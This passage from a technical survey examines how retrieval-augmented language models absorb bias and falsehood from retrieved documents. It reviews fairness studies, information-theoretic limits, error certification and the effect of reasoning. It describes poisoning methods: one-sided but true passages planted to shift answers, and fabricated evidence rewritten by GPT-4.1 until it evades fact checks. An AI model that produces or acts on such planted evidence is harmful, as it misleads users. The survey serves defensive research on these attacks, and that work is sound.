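$E_p$ is the average bias of the documents at that rank, and the constant $c$ combines the generator's own bias with other influences. To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues divided the documents into two groups and set the probability that each rank would draw from one group or the other. They ran four small generators from 2024 with 36 combinations of these probabilities for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five. They fitted the formula to four fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the output bias for the rest.

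The predictions were mostly good as measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For politics, R² ranged from 0.899 to 0.987. For gender, it was at least 0.987 with two documents, and for Llama 3.1 8B it stayed above 0.97 with three and five.

Gemma 2 9B was the exception, with an R² of only 0.398 on gender when given five documents. With ordinary retrieval, it refused to answer 14.5% of the gender questions given one document and 53.6% given five. A refusal counts as zero, so a score near zero can reflect either balanced answers or very few answers. If refusals depend on the particular mix of documents, a simple sum of weights can't predict them. Zhao and colleagues think the refusals may partly explain the poor fit.

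The weights differed between generators and topics. On politics, Llama and Gemma depended most on the first documents, while Qwen 2.5 7B spread its weight more evenly. On gender, Qwen gave more weight to the later documents. With five documents, some weights were negative, meaning a document about a woman at that rank made a male answer slightly more likely. The formula treats each document's effect as independent, so a negative weight may mean the documents interact.

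Suppose a generator uses two documents, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 in the formula. If both documents have a bias of +1, they push the output to +0.6, and the generator needs a constant of −0.6 to cancel the skew. A developer might produce that constant by training the generator to skew its output in the opposite direction.

| Bias at rank 1 | Bias at rank 2 | Output with constant 0 | Output with constant −0.6 |
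|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +0.6 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.6 | −1 (the formula gives −1.2) |

The corrected generator is balanced only at the level of skew it was built for. If someone cleans up the corpus so that the documents are neutral, the output is as skewed as it was before the correction, but in the opposite direction. In the second row, one document from each side doesn't produce a balanced answer, even from a generator with no lean of its own, because the first document counts for more. In the last row, the formula gives a value beyond the end of the scale, so the relationship can't be linear everywhere.

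Zhao and colleagues correct for bias when choosing documents, so the correction can change with the material. Their method uses the fitted weights to select the most relevant documents whose predicted output bias is within 0.1 of zero. The measured bias then fell within that range in 17 of 24 combinations of generator, topic and number of documents. Llama's gender bias with two documents went from −0.80 to +0.02. The method failed for Gemma on politics, where the fitted formula predicted acceptable bias from the ordinary top documents but the measured bias stayed around −0.14.

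Where the corpus had few documents about women, the method had to use less relevant ones. The questions had no single correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a system would lose on ordinary questions.

### Fairness training after retrieval

Fairness alignment trains a model to avoid stereotyped or discriminatory answers. Retrieval can undo part of this effect without changing the model. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested this with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One item says that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and asks who the secretary was. The correct answer is "unknown".

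For each question, the generators received ten sentences retrieved from a collection of 66,695 sentences that express or reverse stereotypes. In the gender results below, a score of zero means the answers show no lean, and a positive score means they favour the historically advantaged group.

| Generator | No documents | Stereotyped sentences | Mixed sentences | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
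| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | −2.4 | 4.6 | −3.1 | −8.4 |

Stereotyped sentences raised all four scores, although developers had trained all these models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. But they lowered GPT-3.5's age bias, which was very high without documents, from 41.8 to 32.6. As in the political tests, retrieval sometimes weakens a strong lean the generator already has.

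Zhang and colleagues also report that bias tends to rise less in larger models, but their gender figures for the instruction-trained Qwen models don't show a steady trend. Stereotyped sentences added 6.5 points at 3 billion parameters, 14.0 at 7 billion and 7.0 at 14 billion. The largest model ended with the lowest score mainly because it started with the lowest.

*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of unfair documents in the corpus and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 2 on BBQ, on predicting students' reading scores and on continuing conversations. A corpus with 20% unfair documents was enough to produce biased answers, and for most models the bias grew as that share rose. Removing only the best-known biases from the corpus did not keep answers fair. GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the remaining biased documents concerned nationality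 or sexual orientation.

The models often became less fair even with a corpus that contained no unfair documents. Hu and colleagues found that retrieval made the models less likely to answer "I do not know", which is the right answer to many BBQ questions. They suggest that the documents made the models more confident. The design of the corpus may also have contributed, because the fair documents were BBQ questions with enough context to settle them, together with the correct answers, so they gave the model examples of definite answers to very similar questions. A corpus of ordinary articles might not have this effect.

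The two studies disagree about which kinds of fairness are most easily damaged. Hu and colleagues saw larger losses on age and religion than on race in the GPT models, and infer that developers pay less attention to those subjects. Zhang and colleagues saw the largest increases on gender and race. The studies used different documents and measures, so the ranking of subjects probably doesn't carry over to other systems.

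Refusals also complicate these comparisons. The Llama 2 models looked fairer than the GPT models on BBQ, but the smaller one refused 10% of the questions even without retrieval. The earlier version of *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 answered fewer than half of the BBQ questions correctly. A model that answers almost at random can score as fair because its answers show no consistent bias.

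Mistral 7B is a more extreme case in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Without documents, it refused every gender question, so its bias was zero. With one retrieved document, it refused only 0.9% of them, and its bias was −0.78, almost the same as the retriever's −0.80. Llama 3.1 8B, which refused nothing, went from −0.07 to −0.80. In both cases, the generator's low bias without documents gave almost no protection once it was given one.

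Llama scored −0.07 when Zhao and colleagues had it choose between a man and a woman, but the same model scored −0.52 when Kim and colleagues asked it to come up with a name. A developer who tests a generator with only one type of question could easily miss a bias that appears with the other.

### True passages, one-sided answers

Stereotypes are often recognisable, so a trained model can react to them. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) studied passages that are factually correct and politely written but consistently present one side of a disputed question. When such passages fill the top-k, they crowd out the other views. The answers of Llama 3, GPT-4.1 and a small version of DeepSeek R1 shifted towards the side the passages favoured.

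Fact-checking doesn't help here because there is no false statement to find. Wu and Saxena argue that prompting a model to think critically fails for a similar reason. Existing retrieval methods that try to include varied viewpoints either admitted many of the one-sided passages or discarded many useful ones.

To measure the lean of a passage, they start with a small set of passages that take different views on the same question. An embedding model turns these into vectors, and a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the vectors differ most. The position of any passage $d$ along this direction $u$ is its polarization score:

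$$PS(d) = u^{\top}E(d)$$

In this formula, $E(d)$ is the passage's vector. Supportive passages tend to lie at one end, opposing passages at the other and neutral ones in between. For passages on 50 questions, the order of the scores closely matched the order of GPT-5.2's ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.896 (1 is a perfect match). Both judgements are automatic, however, and people may see the passages differently. The direction of greatest difference could also reflect something other than viewpoint, such as style, if the starting passages differ in it.

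Filtering out passages based on this score before they reached the generator reduced the bias of the answers by a factor of more than 6.2. Like the selection method of Zhao and colleagues, the filter improves the evidence without changing the generator. It may also remove honest passages, since a sincere argument for one side can have the same score as a planted one.

### Could a generator correct for skew it notices?

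A generator that adjusts its correction to the documents could in theory avoid the problem of the fixed constant. It would in effect use the documents' facts and ignore their lean. In the example with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, it would need a correction of −0.6 for two documents at +1, none for neutral documents and +0.6 for two documents at −1.

Better generation seems able to compensate for some kinds of skew. Hu and colleagues added instructions against bias to the prompt when every retrieved document was toxic. The toxicity of GPT-4o mini's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.062 to 0.049 with one instruction and to 0.034 with another. Having a GPT-4 model summarise the documents first also helped. The summaries left out much of the offensive text, which lowered the toxicity of the retrieved material from 0.714 to 0.202. But toxic language is visible in a single sentence, so the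 generator can drop it without any information about the rest of the corpus.

One-sidedness is harder to detect. If five passages all argue against raising the minimum wage, a capable generator can detect that they agree and add the opposing arguments from memory. Its answer then depends partly on its own political lean, which was strongly liberal in four of the six generators that Kim and colleagues tested. The five passages also don't show whether the retriever left out the other side or informed opinion really is that one-sided. Determining that would require information about the documents the retriever did not return.

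With the famous singer, the generator has even less evidence of skew. One page about Michael Jackson is not skewed, and naming him is a good answer. A generator that handles each question separately has no record of how often it has named men. It could name both a man and a woman, or choose at random among several suitable people, but it would then be following a general policy, not detecting a fault in the documents.

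None of these experiments directly tests a generator that estimates the skew and adjusts its answer by the right amount. The generators date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may detect more of the skew. But better detection would not show what the answer should be without the skew.

### Is an even split the right target?

Kim and colleagues treat a score of zero as the goal, which suits questions that a man or a woman, or a liberal or a conservative, could answer equally well. Zhao and colleagues use the same score but warn against applying it more widely. They designed their questions so that both options were equally plausible, and they reject the idea that options should always appear equally often. Because refusals count as zero, they want readers to consider the refusal rate along with the bias.

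Both groups also question whether the documents should be balanced. Much of the earlier research on search engines and recommendations tries to give the people or products in a ranking a fair share of attention. Zhao and colleagues argue that this goal doesn't transfer directly to retrieval-augmented systems, because users read the answer and the documents are mainly material for it. Kim and colleagues raise the practical objection that making each component fair by itself can leave the whole system biased, as their results with neutral embedders suggest.

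Wu and Saxena instead measure how far an answer moves from the one the system gives without the one-sided passages. This avoids assuming that the truth lies halfway between two camps, but it takes the original corpus as the reference, including any bias it already had.

For questions of fact, reflecting the weight of the evidence matters more than retrieving equal numbers of documents from each side. If ten careful trials find that a diet is harmful and two small ones find that it helps, a top-k set with one document from each side would score zero and still mislead the reader.

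## What a generator can and cannot recover in principle

When a generator gives a wrong answer from bad documents, it may have failed to use the right information, or that information may have been missing. Better generation can fix only the first problem, and accuracy scores alone don't show which one occurred. When false documents pushed Qwen3-32B below its closed-book accuracy, many of the lost answers were still in the model's memory. But when the only passage on the invented Aster Institute names the wrong city, the right city isn't anywhere in the system.

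### A limit on what the answer can contain

Let $Y$ be the true answer, $Q$ the question, $D$ the retrieved documents and $M$ the model's parametric knowledge. The generator computes its output $A$ from $Q$, $D$ and $M$, perhaps with some randomness in the choice of words, and has no other access to $Y$. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that processing data can't add information about anything outside the data. Here it gives

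$$I(Y;A\mid Q)\;\le\; I(Y;D,M\mid Q)\;=\;I(Y;M\mid Q)+I(Y;D\mid M,Q)$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Answering a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit. The limit on the right is the sum of the information about the answer in the memory, $I(Y;M\mid Q)$, and the information the documents add to it, $I(Y;D\mid M,Q)$. The inequality and the chain rule behind the equals sign are textbook results. Their application to memory and documents and the worked examples below are original derivations, not published theorems.

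Longer reasoning, better instructions and more careful comparison of passages change how the generator uses its inputs. They can bring the answer closer to the limit but can't raise that limit. Training on more text can increase the memory's contribution to the limit. Another source, a date or an author's name can increase the documents' contribution if it adds information about the answer that the model doesn't already have. When a reasoning model searches the web, the new pages become part of $D$, so some of the gain comes from new evidence.

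*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* makes a similar division for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It splits the total error into a "Bayes gap", how far the trained model falls short of the best possible predictor, and a remainder that doesn't depend on the model.

Corrupted documents, written $\tilde D$, have a limit between those for no documents and clean ones:

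$$I(Y;M\mid Q)\;\le\; I(Y;\tilde D,M\mid Q)\;\le\; I(Y;D,M\mid Q)$$

The lower bound holds because an ideal generator could ignore the documents, so on average it would do at least as well with corrupted documents as with none. By this standard, Qwen's fall below its closed-book accuracy was avoidable. The upper bound holds because corrupting a document is also a form of processing, as long as whoever corrupted it knew nothing about the answer beyond what the clean document and the question contained.

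But the ideal generator knows how often the documents are false and in what way. Qwen had no such knowledge, and its prompt didn't warn it. The best achievable accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid Q,D,M)\Big]$$

which means choosing the most probable answer each time, given everything in the prompt and the memory. Those probabilities depend on how reliable the documents are, so a generator that misjudges this can reason flawlessly and still fall short.

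### Questions that need no evidence

The limit doesn't restrict accuracy when the question $Q$ determines the answer $Y$. Every term in the inequality is then zero, so it holds whatever the generator answers. For example, if a retrieved page gives 17 × 24 as 418, a generator can do the multiplication and answer 408. It may still make a mistake, but only through a failure of computation, which mutual information doesn't measure. The same is true of a proof, or of a program that the question specifies completely.

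Other questions need both evidence and computation. Suppose a company's report gives total costs of 520, but the listed items add up to 502. The generator can't know the costs without the report, but it can find the swapped digits by adding up the items, because the correct information is still in the document. If someone had altered the items to match the false total, the generator couldn't find the error this way.

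For a drug dose based on body weight, a generator can check the multiplication but can't work out whether the amount per kilogram comes from a withdrawn guideline. A model that solves mathematics problems correctly despite false documents may therefore still be misled by such documents on questions of medical fact.

### Two worlds with the same prompt

Imagine two worlds. In one, the Aster Institute was founded in Northbridge, and a clerk entered Southbridge by mistake. In the other, it was founded in Southbridge and the clerk made no mistake. The passage names Southbridge in both worlds, the question is the same, and the model learned nothing about the institute in training. The generator therefore receives identical inputs and gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. Its chance of success is $p_N$ in the Northbridge world and $p_S$ in the Southbridge world, and since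 it can give only one final answer,

$$p_N+p_S\le 1$$

If two worlds give a generator the same inputs but have different correct answers, a generator that answers correctly 95% of the time in one world does so at most 5% of the time in the other. This holds regardless of model size or amount of reasoning, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two worlds. Abstaining lowers both success rates but avoids false statements.

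The two worlds need not be equally likely. If the Northbridge world has probability $\pi$, overall accuracy is at most the larger of $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. In a corpus where 95% of such passages are correct, the most accurate policy is to answer "Southbridge", even though this is wrong whenever the clerk has made a mistake.

The argument fails if the inputs differ in any relevant way. If the Eiffel Tower stood in Madrid, the model's training texts and parameters would have been different. A second page about the Aster Institute or a record of the clerk's edit could also differ between the worlds.

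Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a related result for a model that sees only the question. Their example asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion in a world where the study exists and abstain in a world where it doesn't. Because the question is the same in both worlds, the model can't respond correctly in each with probability above one half. Retrieval removes this obstacle if the documents differ between the worlds. But if someone has posted a convincing page about the invented study, the inputs can be identical again, so Mason and Anand warn that a web corpus containing such fabrications isn't enough.

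### How reliable a document must be to change the answer

In most cases, the model's memory provides some evidence about the answer but doesn't settle it. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. The model's memory is right with probability 0.8, and a single document is right with probability $r$, its reliability. Their errors are independent, and neither source favours one answer.

If the generator's memory and the document agree, there's usually nothing to decide. If they disagree, either the memory is right and the document wrong, with probability $0.8(1-r)$, or the reverse, with probability $0.2r$. These probabilities are equal at $r = 0.8$. The generator should keep its own answer when $r$ is below 0.8 and take the document's when $r$ is above it. For any $r$ of at least 0.5, the best rule's accuracy is therefore the larger of 0.8 and $r$.

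| Document reliability $r$ | Information the document adds to memory (bits) | Accuracy from always following the document | Accuracy of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 100% | 100% |

When a question has two possible answers, a document with a reliability of 0.1 is as informative as one with a reliability of 0.9. If a source is known to be wrong nine times out of ten, the generator can give the opposite answer and be right 90% of the time. A document is least informative when its reliability is 0.5.

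A document can also be informative without changing any answer. With $r$ = 0.6, the best rule is always to answer from memory, but that answer is right 86% of the time when the document matches it and 73% when it doesn't. The generator could use this difference to decide when to add a warning or abstain.

The example also shows why the override rate is hard to interpret. With $r$ = 0.9, the best rule follows every document, so its override rate is 100%. With $r$ = 0.7, the best rule ignores every document, so its override rate is zero. A high override rate may therefore result from a sensible policy for a corpus that is usually right. Testers who supply only false documents can't distinguish such a policy from gullibility, so they also need to know how the generator treats correct documents that contradict its memory.

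Now suppose half the documents are always right and the other half always wrong. Without labels, any given document is as likely to be wrong as right, so the best score is 0.8, from memory alone. If each document has a label identifying its half, the generator can follow the right ones and reverse the wrong ones, and it scores 1.0. Neither the label nor the document alone contains information about the answer, but together they determine it. Provenance can serve as this kind of label.

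If the label is imperfect and correct with probability $t$, the best possible score is the larger of 0.8 and $t$, so a label that is right 75% of the time doesn't change any answers.

Accuracy also improves when the model's confidence indicates which of its remembered answers are reliable. If the model is certain and right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is still 80%. With documents that are right 70% of the time, it can keep its own answers on the certain half and use the documents for the rest, which raises its accuracy to 85%. Wu, Wu and Zou's correction for GPT-4o applied the same principle by comparing the model's confidence with and without the retrieved text.

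All of these numbers depend on the model's errors being independent of the errors in the retrieved documents. If a model learned a misconception from the same web pages that the retriever returns, those pages will repeat the misconception. Documents that always match the model's memory add no information, however accurate they are.

### Why a false answer rarely reveals the true one

Reversing a document works in the example because there are only two possible answers, so ruling out one leaves the other. But learning that the Aster Institute was not founded in Southbridge still leaves every other city possible.

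Suppose there are $K$ possible answers, with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones. Half the documents are again always right, half always wrong, and each has a correct label. The best score is

$$\tfrac12\left[\,1+0.8+\frac{0.2}{(K-1)^2}\right]$$

The 1 is the generator's accuracy when the document is correct, and the 0.8 is the accuracy of its memory, which it uses when the document is false. The fraction is the gain from ruling out the false document's answer. This helps only when the memory holds the same wrong answer, and even then the generator has to guess among the others. With labels, the score is 100% for two possible answers, 91.1% for four and 90.1% for ten, compared with 80% in each case without labels. On open questions, most of the label's value therefore comes from showing which documents to trust, since the generator just falls back on its memory when it knows a document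 is false.

If the memory is empty and there are very many possible answers, the label hardly improves accuracy. The generator gets half the questions right by following the documents, with or without the label. But the label lets it abstain on the other half instead of giving a false answer.

A generator can also reverse errors that follow a known rule. If a database consistently labels weights in pounds as kilograms, a generator that knows this can recover the correct weights.

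### A published ceiling on reliability

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derived a general ceiling from the data processing inequality in July 2026. With $X$ for everything in the model's input, the reliability ceiling is

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the input. If the input resolves three of four bits, the ceiling is 0.75. This is a share of the uncertainty and can't be read as a prediction that 75% of answers will be right. Arithmetic and formal proofs have a ceiling of 1.

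Majumdar divides the remaining gap into a part that more context could close and a part that would remain whatever the context, because people legitimately differ about the right output, as with a poem. Missing facts belong to the first part, so the framework treats factual questions as solvable in principle.

Another theorem in the paper shows that adding context never lowers the ceiling for an ideal reader. Actual generators can fall further below that ceiling as they receive more text, so the theorem is consistent with the measured damage from false documents. The theorem covers only added context, and a false document that replaces a true one in the top-k can lower the ceiling.

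The proof assumes that the model's output depends only on its input. Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as outside the input, but a trained model stores some of that knowledge in its parameters. If $X$ includes only the prompt, a model that has memorized enough relevant facts could exceed the supposed upper bound. The inequality at the start of this section avoids this problem by listing $M$ separately.

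Majumdar also derives a minimum failure rate from the ceiling, but this bound becomes trivial for tasks whose outputs are nearly determined, which limits its use for short factual answers. The theory explains which kinds of improvement can help but doesn't predict how many questions a given system will get wrong.

### Conflict with memory is not the same as falsehood

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to calculate whether retrieval helps or harms at each token, the word or piece of a word that a model generates in one step. They treat the output as a blend of two distributions, one from the model's knowledge and one from the retrieved text. The balance between them depends on

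$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z)\big)}_{\text{benefit}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z^*)\big)}_{\text{detriment}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. $p_R$ is the distribution of the retrieved text, $p(\cdot\mid z)$ is what the model predicts from its own knowledge, and $p(\cdot\mid z^*)$ is what it predicts after inferring the retrieved text's theme. The benefit is large when the text contains much that the model didn't predict from its own knowledge. The detriment is large when the text still differs from the model's predictions after it has inferred the theme, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resistance from conflicting knowledge.

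The benefit and detriment of retrieved documents are hard to compute directly, so Tok-RAG uses a derived shortcut to compare them. If the model's prediction with documents is closer to the documents' distribution than to its own prediction without documents, the benefit outweighs the detriment. Tok-RAG runs the model with and without documents, and when the two runs produce different tokens, it uses this comparison to choose between them. On question-answering tasks with OPT, Llama 2 and Mistral, all since superseded, it did better than methods that needed extra training.

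The derivation models language as a hidden Markov process, in which an unseen state determines each token, and relies on several approximations. The shortcut correlates only approximately with the difference above.

A more basic problem is that the formula has no term for truth. Xu and colleagues call divergence from the model's knowledge a benefit because a perfect text would match the true distribution, but a false text can diverge just as much. If the model has learned nothing about the Aster Institute, "Southbridge" doesn't conflict with anything it has learned, so the false passage counts as a benefit. A correct page about a recent reversal in medical guidance does conflict with what the model learned and can count as a detriment. The two-worlds argument also applies here, because any score calculated only from the text and the model is the same in both worlds.

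Conflict with the model's memory can still be a useful warning sign when that memory is usually right. How well decoding methods based on such conflict work is an empirical question.

### Certifying the error of a whole system

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) bounds a system's error without identifying where it comes from. Developers run the complete system on a set of questions with known answers, average the error and add a margin for chance. If the system makes the same kind of errors in later use, its true average error is below this total with a chosen level of confidence. For example, a 20% error rate on 1,000 questions would give a certified maximum of just over 22% at 90% confidence.

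Such a certificate can cover corrupted evidence. If 5% of the calibration questions retrieve false documents and the same share of later questions do, the measured error already includes the mistakes those documents cause. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answers to the calibration questions, but not which documents are false.

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Kang and colleagues extend it to cases that differ by a limited amount, measured by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In their tests, the certificate remained informative up to a distance of 0.2.

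That allows little new corruption, according to a calculation made for this report. If the retrieved documents count as part of each case, and a share $e$ of cases contains a kind of corruption absent from the calibration set, the distance $\rho$ satisfies $e=1-(1-\rho^2)^2$. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to only about 8% of cases. In the original theorem, the distance covers changes in the questions and answers but not in the corpus, so developers would have to recalibrate after someone altered the documents.

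Developers' own choices can also make the estimate unreliable. C-RAG corrects for trying several settings from a fixed list. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) addresses a more open-ended process, in which developers or models repeatedly rerank documents, edit prompts and reuse the same validation questions. These choices can leak information from the test into the system even if every retrieved item is relevant.

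Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval probably lowers the certified risk, under conditions that exclude much of what makes corrupted evidence difficult. They analyse a one-layer transformer and treat each retrieved example as a single token. They assume that the retriever ranks examples with the same meaning as the query above others, and that the model gives them some attention and predicts better than chance. With a very large knowledge base, the retriever adds at most $25/(16N)$ to the probability that the result fails, where $N$ is the number of retrieved examples. This bound is 31% for five examples and 16% for ten.

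In the proof, a retrieved example counts as good if it matches the query in meaning, even if it gives a false answer. Retrieval lowered the certified risk in experiments with Llama 2 7B on four text-generation datasets, but those experiments didn't use deliberately falsified documents.

### Whether training can teach the difference

Even when documents contain signs that they are unreliable, a generator has to learn to use those signs. Mason and Anand argue that this can be impossible if the supervisor who rewards the generator's answers lacks the resources to check them.

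Mason and Anand consider a supervisor that rewards a generator's answers during training and has a fixed budget for verifying them. Suppose the generator makes the same plausible claim in two situations, one where it may be correct and one where it's a fabrication, and checking it would exceed the budget in both. The supervisor sees the same question and answer each time, so it gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that training can't teach the generator to make the claim in one situation and abstain in the other. Adding supervisors doesn't help if each sees only the text that the previous one saw.

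The proof's weak point is the step from equal rewards to equal training. The retrieved documents can differ between the two situations even if the answers are identical, so the updates to the model need not be the same. Questions that are easy to check could also teach a generator that undated pages are often wrong, and it could apply this to questions that nobody checks. The proof doesn't rule out such generalisation because it covers only what the unverifiable cases can teach. Mason and Anand also limit the result to supervision during deployment and acknowledge that people who prepare training data can spend much longer on each example.

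They suggest giving the supervisor more than text, such as verifiable links from each claim to its source, or the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model was at each token. They tested entropy on 200 questions with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half had no correct answer, for instance because they were about invented people. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Checking a fifth of the responses raised this to 82.8% when they were chosen by length and to 86.7% when they were chosen by entropy.

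Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its output, not whether its evidence is true. In the same experiments, fabricated citations had low entropy because the models produced them fluently. Entropy would probably also be low when a generator copies a clear but false passage.

### Documents as noisy examples

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple model in which retrieving more documents can increase the error. Each document pairs a numerical input $x$ with a numerical output $y$, where $y=x^\top\beta$ plus random noise. The generator must predict the output for a new input without knowing the weights $\beta$. It receives $m$ ordinary examples and $n$ retrieved examples whose inputs are close to the new input.

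An earlier linear model, in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024), had suggested that retrieving similar examples acts like having a larger sample. Guo and colleagues let the retrieved examples be noisier than the others. For a single layer of linear attention, a much simplified transformer, their upper bound on the error contains these two parts, up to constant factors:

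$$\underbrace{\frac{d^2 n}{(m+n)^2}\,\sigma_{\text{rag}}^2}_{\text{noise in retrieved examples}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\lVert\beta\rVert^2\left[\frac dm+d^2\left(\frac{n}{m+n}\right)^2\right]}_{\text{bias}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input features and $\sigma_{\text{rag}}^2$ is the variance of the noise in the retrieved examples. When the number of retrieved examples $n$ is large, the noise averages out and its contribution to the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The bias grows because the attention layer was trained on inputs spread in all directions, while the retrieved inputs cluster around the query. With $m = 10$, the factor $(n/(m+n))^2$ rises from 0.03 for two retrieved examples to 0.25 for ten and 0.81 for ninety. The error therefore levels off above its minimum, and the best number of retrieved examples is finite.

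Guo and colleagues also consider noise that increases with distance from the query, as when lower-ranked passages are less reliable. If the noise increases fast enough, the error grows without limit as the system retrieves more passages.

This apparent limit on retrieval comes from the generator, because the examples contain information that a better procedure could recover. Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, compared two ways of combining data retrieved for training under the same kind of increasing noise. With attention that gives every example a fixed, equal weight, the bias grew without limit even when the retriever had chosen the right source. With ordinary least squares, a standard method of fitting a line, the avoidable error kept shrinking in proportion to $1/n$. In simulations, weighting the examples by their reliability also removed the attention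 layer's instability.

But least squares doesn't protect against data from the wrong source. Lad and Hao show that the error then includes at least $(n/(m+n))^2\,\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the correct weights and those of any wrong source. This bound approaches $\Delta^2$ as the system retrieves more data from the wrong source.

Both papers also assume that the noise in the examples averages to zero, which is reasonable for careless measurements but not for a planted claim or a widely copied mistake. If ten documents each misstate a figure by about 10 in random directions, their average is typically off by about 3. If all ten copied the same figure that is 10 too high, the average is 10 too high, and their agreement makes the wrong figure look reliable.

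## Whether more capable models and longer reasoning help

Reasoning cannsupply a fact that is in neither the documents nor the model's memory. But a generator often has something to check a false document against, and a more capable model, or one that reasons longer before answering, might make better use of it. Yang, Ma and Du found large differences between models given the same false documents, but those models differed in maker, size, training and reasoning all at once. Studies that vary fewer of these factors have reached opposite conclusions.

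### Reasoning switched on and off

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, tested two small models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. One of their questions quotes a remark that nobody goes to a restaurant called Rebecca's Bistro any more because it's too crowded. The model has to say whether the figure of speech is an apostrophe or a paradox. The correct answer is paradox, since a rhetorical apostrophe addresses an absent person or a thing. But the model is also given a misleading note that defines an apostrophe only as the punctuation mark, as in "Rebecca's".

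Reasoning could correct the error here or preserve it. A model that checks the note against its memory can recall the rhetorical meaning and reject the note. If the model instead accepts the note, it can reason that the text contains "Rebecca's", that "Rebecca's" contains an apostrophe, and that the answer is therefore "apostrophe". Each step follows from the one before, so more steps won't expose the error unless one of them rechecks the note.

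Elaborating on a false claim can also make it look better supported than it is. Suppose a model considers two possible answers equally likely, then retrieves a document that is 60% likely to be right, which gives odds of 3 to 2 for the document's answer. If the model derives three consequences from the document and treats each as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds become (3/2)⁴, or about 5 to 1, and its confidence rises from 60% to 84%. But the consequences depend on the document being right, so they add no evidence.

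The full test had 6,828 school science questions. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading short notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the combinations.

| Notes in the prompt | Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | Hunyuan 7B, reasoning off | Hunyuan 7B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
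| One irrelevant | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| One misleading | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two misleading | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage from misinformation. Two misleading notes lowered Qwen's score by 19.2 points with reasoning and 11.5 without. However, reasoning gave the higher score in 25 of the study's 26 comparisons, all except Hunyuan with two misleading notes.

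Reasoning can increase the damage and still be worth having, because it also raises the number of questions that the model gets right on its own. Let $c$ be closed-book accuracy and $o$ the override rate. If we ignore the few wrong answers that false text happens to correct, accuracy with false text is $c(1-o)$, and reasoning pays off when

$$c_{\text{on}}\,(1-o_{\text{on}}) \;>\; c_{\text{off}}\,(1-o_{\text{off}})$$

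For Qwen, $c$ is 0.962 with reasoning and 0.864 without. If the override rate is 10% without reasoning, Qwen does better with reasoning as long as the override rate with reasoning stays below about 19%. On questions where reasoning doesn't improve closed-book accuracy, any increase in the override rate is a net loss.

The last row of the table shows that reasoning helps more when the model can compare a misleading note with a helpful one. It added 7.3 points for Qwen when both notes were present, but only 3.7 points when the misleading note stood alone. Longer responses did not help by themselves. With reasoning on, the models wrote more when given misleading notes than when given helpful or irrelevant ones, perhaps to reconcile the notes with their internal knowledge, but they still gave more wrong answers.

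### Evidence refined until it passes a check

Reasoning did more harm than good in an experiment in *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims and wrote evidence for each. It then reviewed its drafts, flagged whatever conflicted with widely known facts, and rewrote the evidence to remove the conflict while keeping the false claim. The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table covers the hardest claims, which stay close to the original article but distort its conclusion.

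| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After three rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
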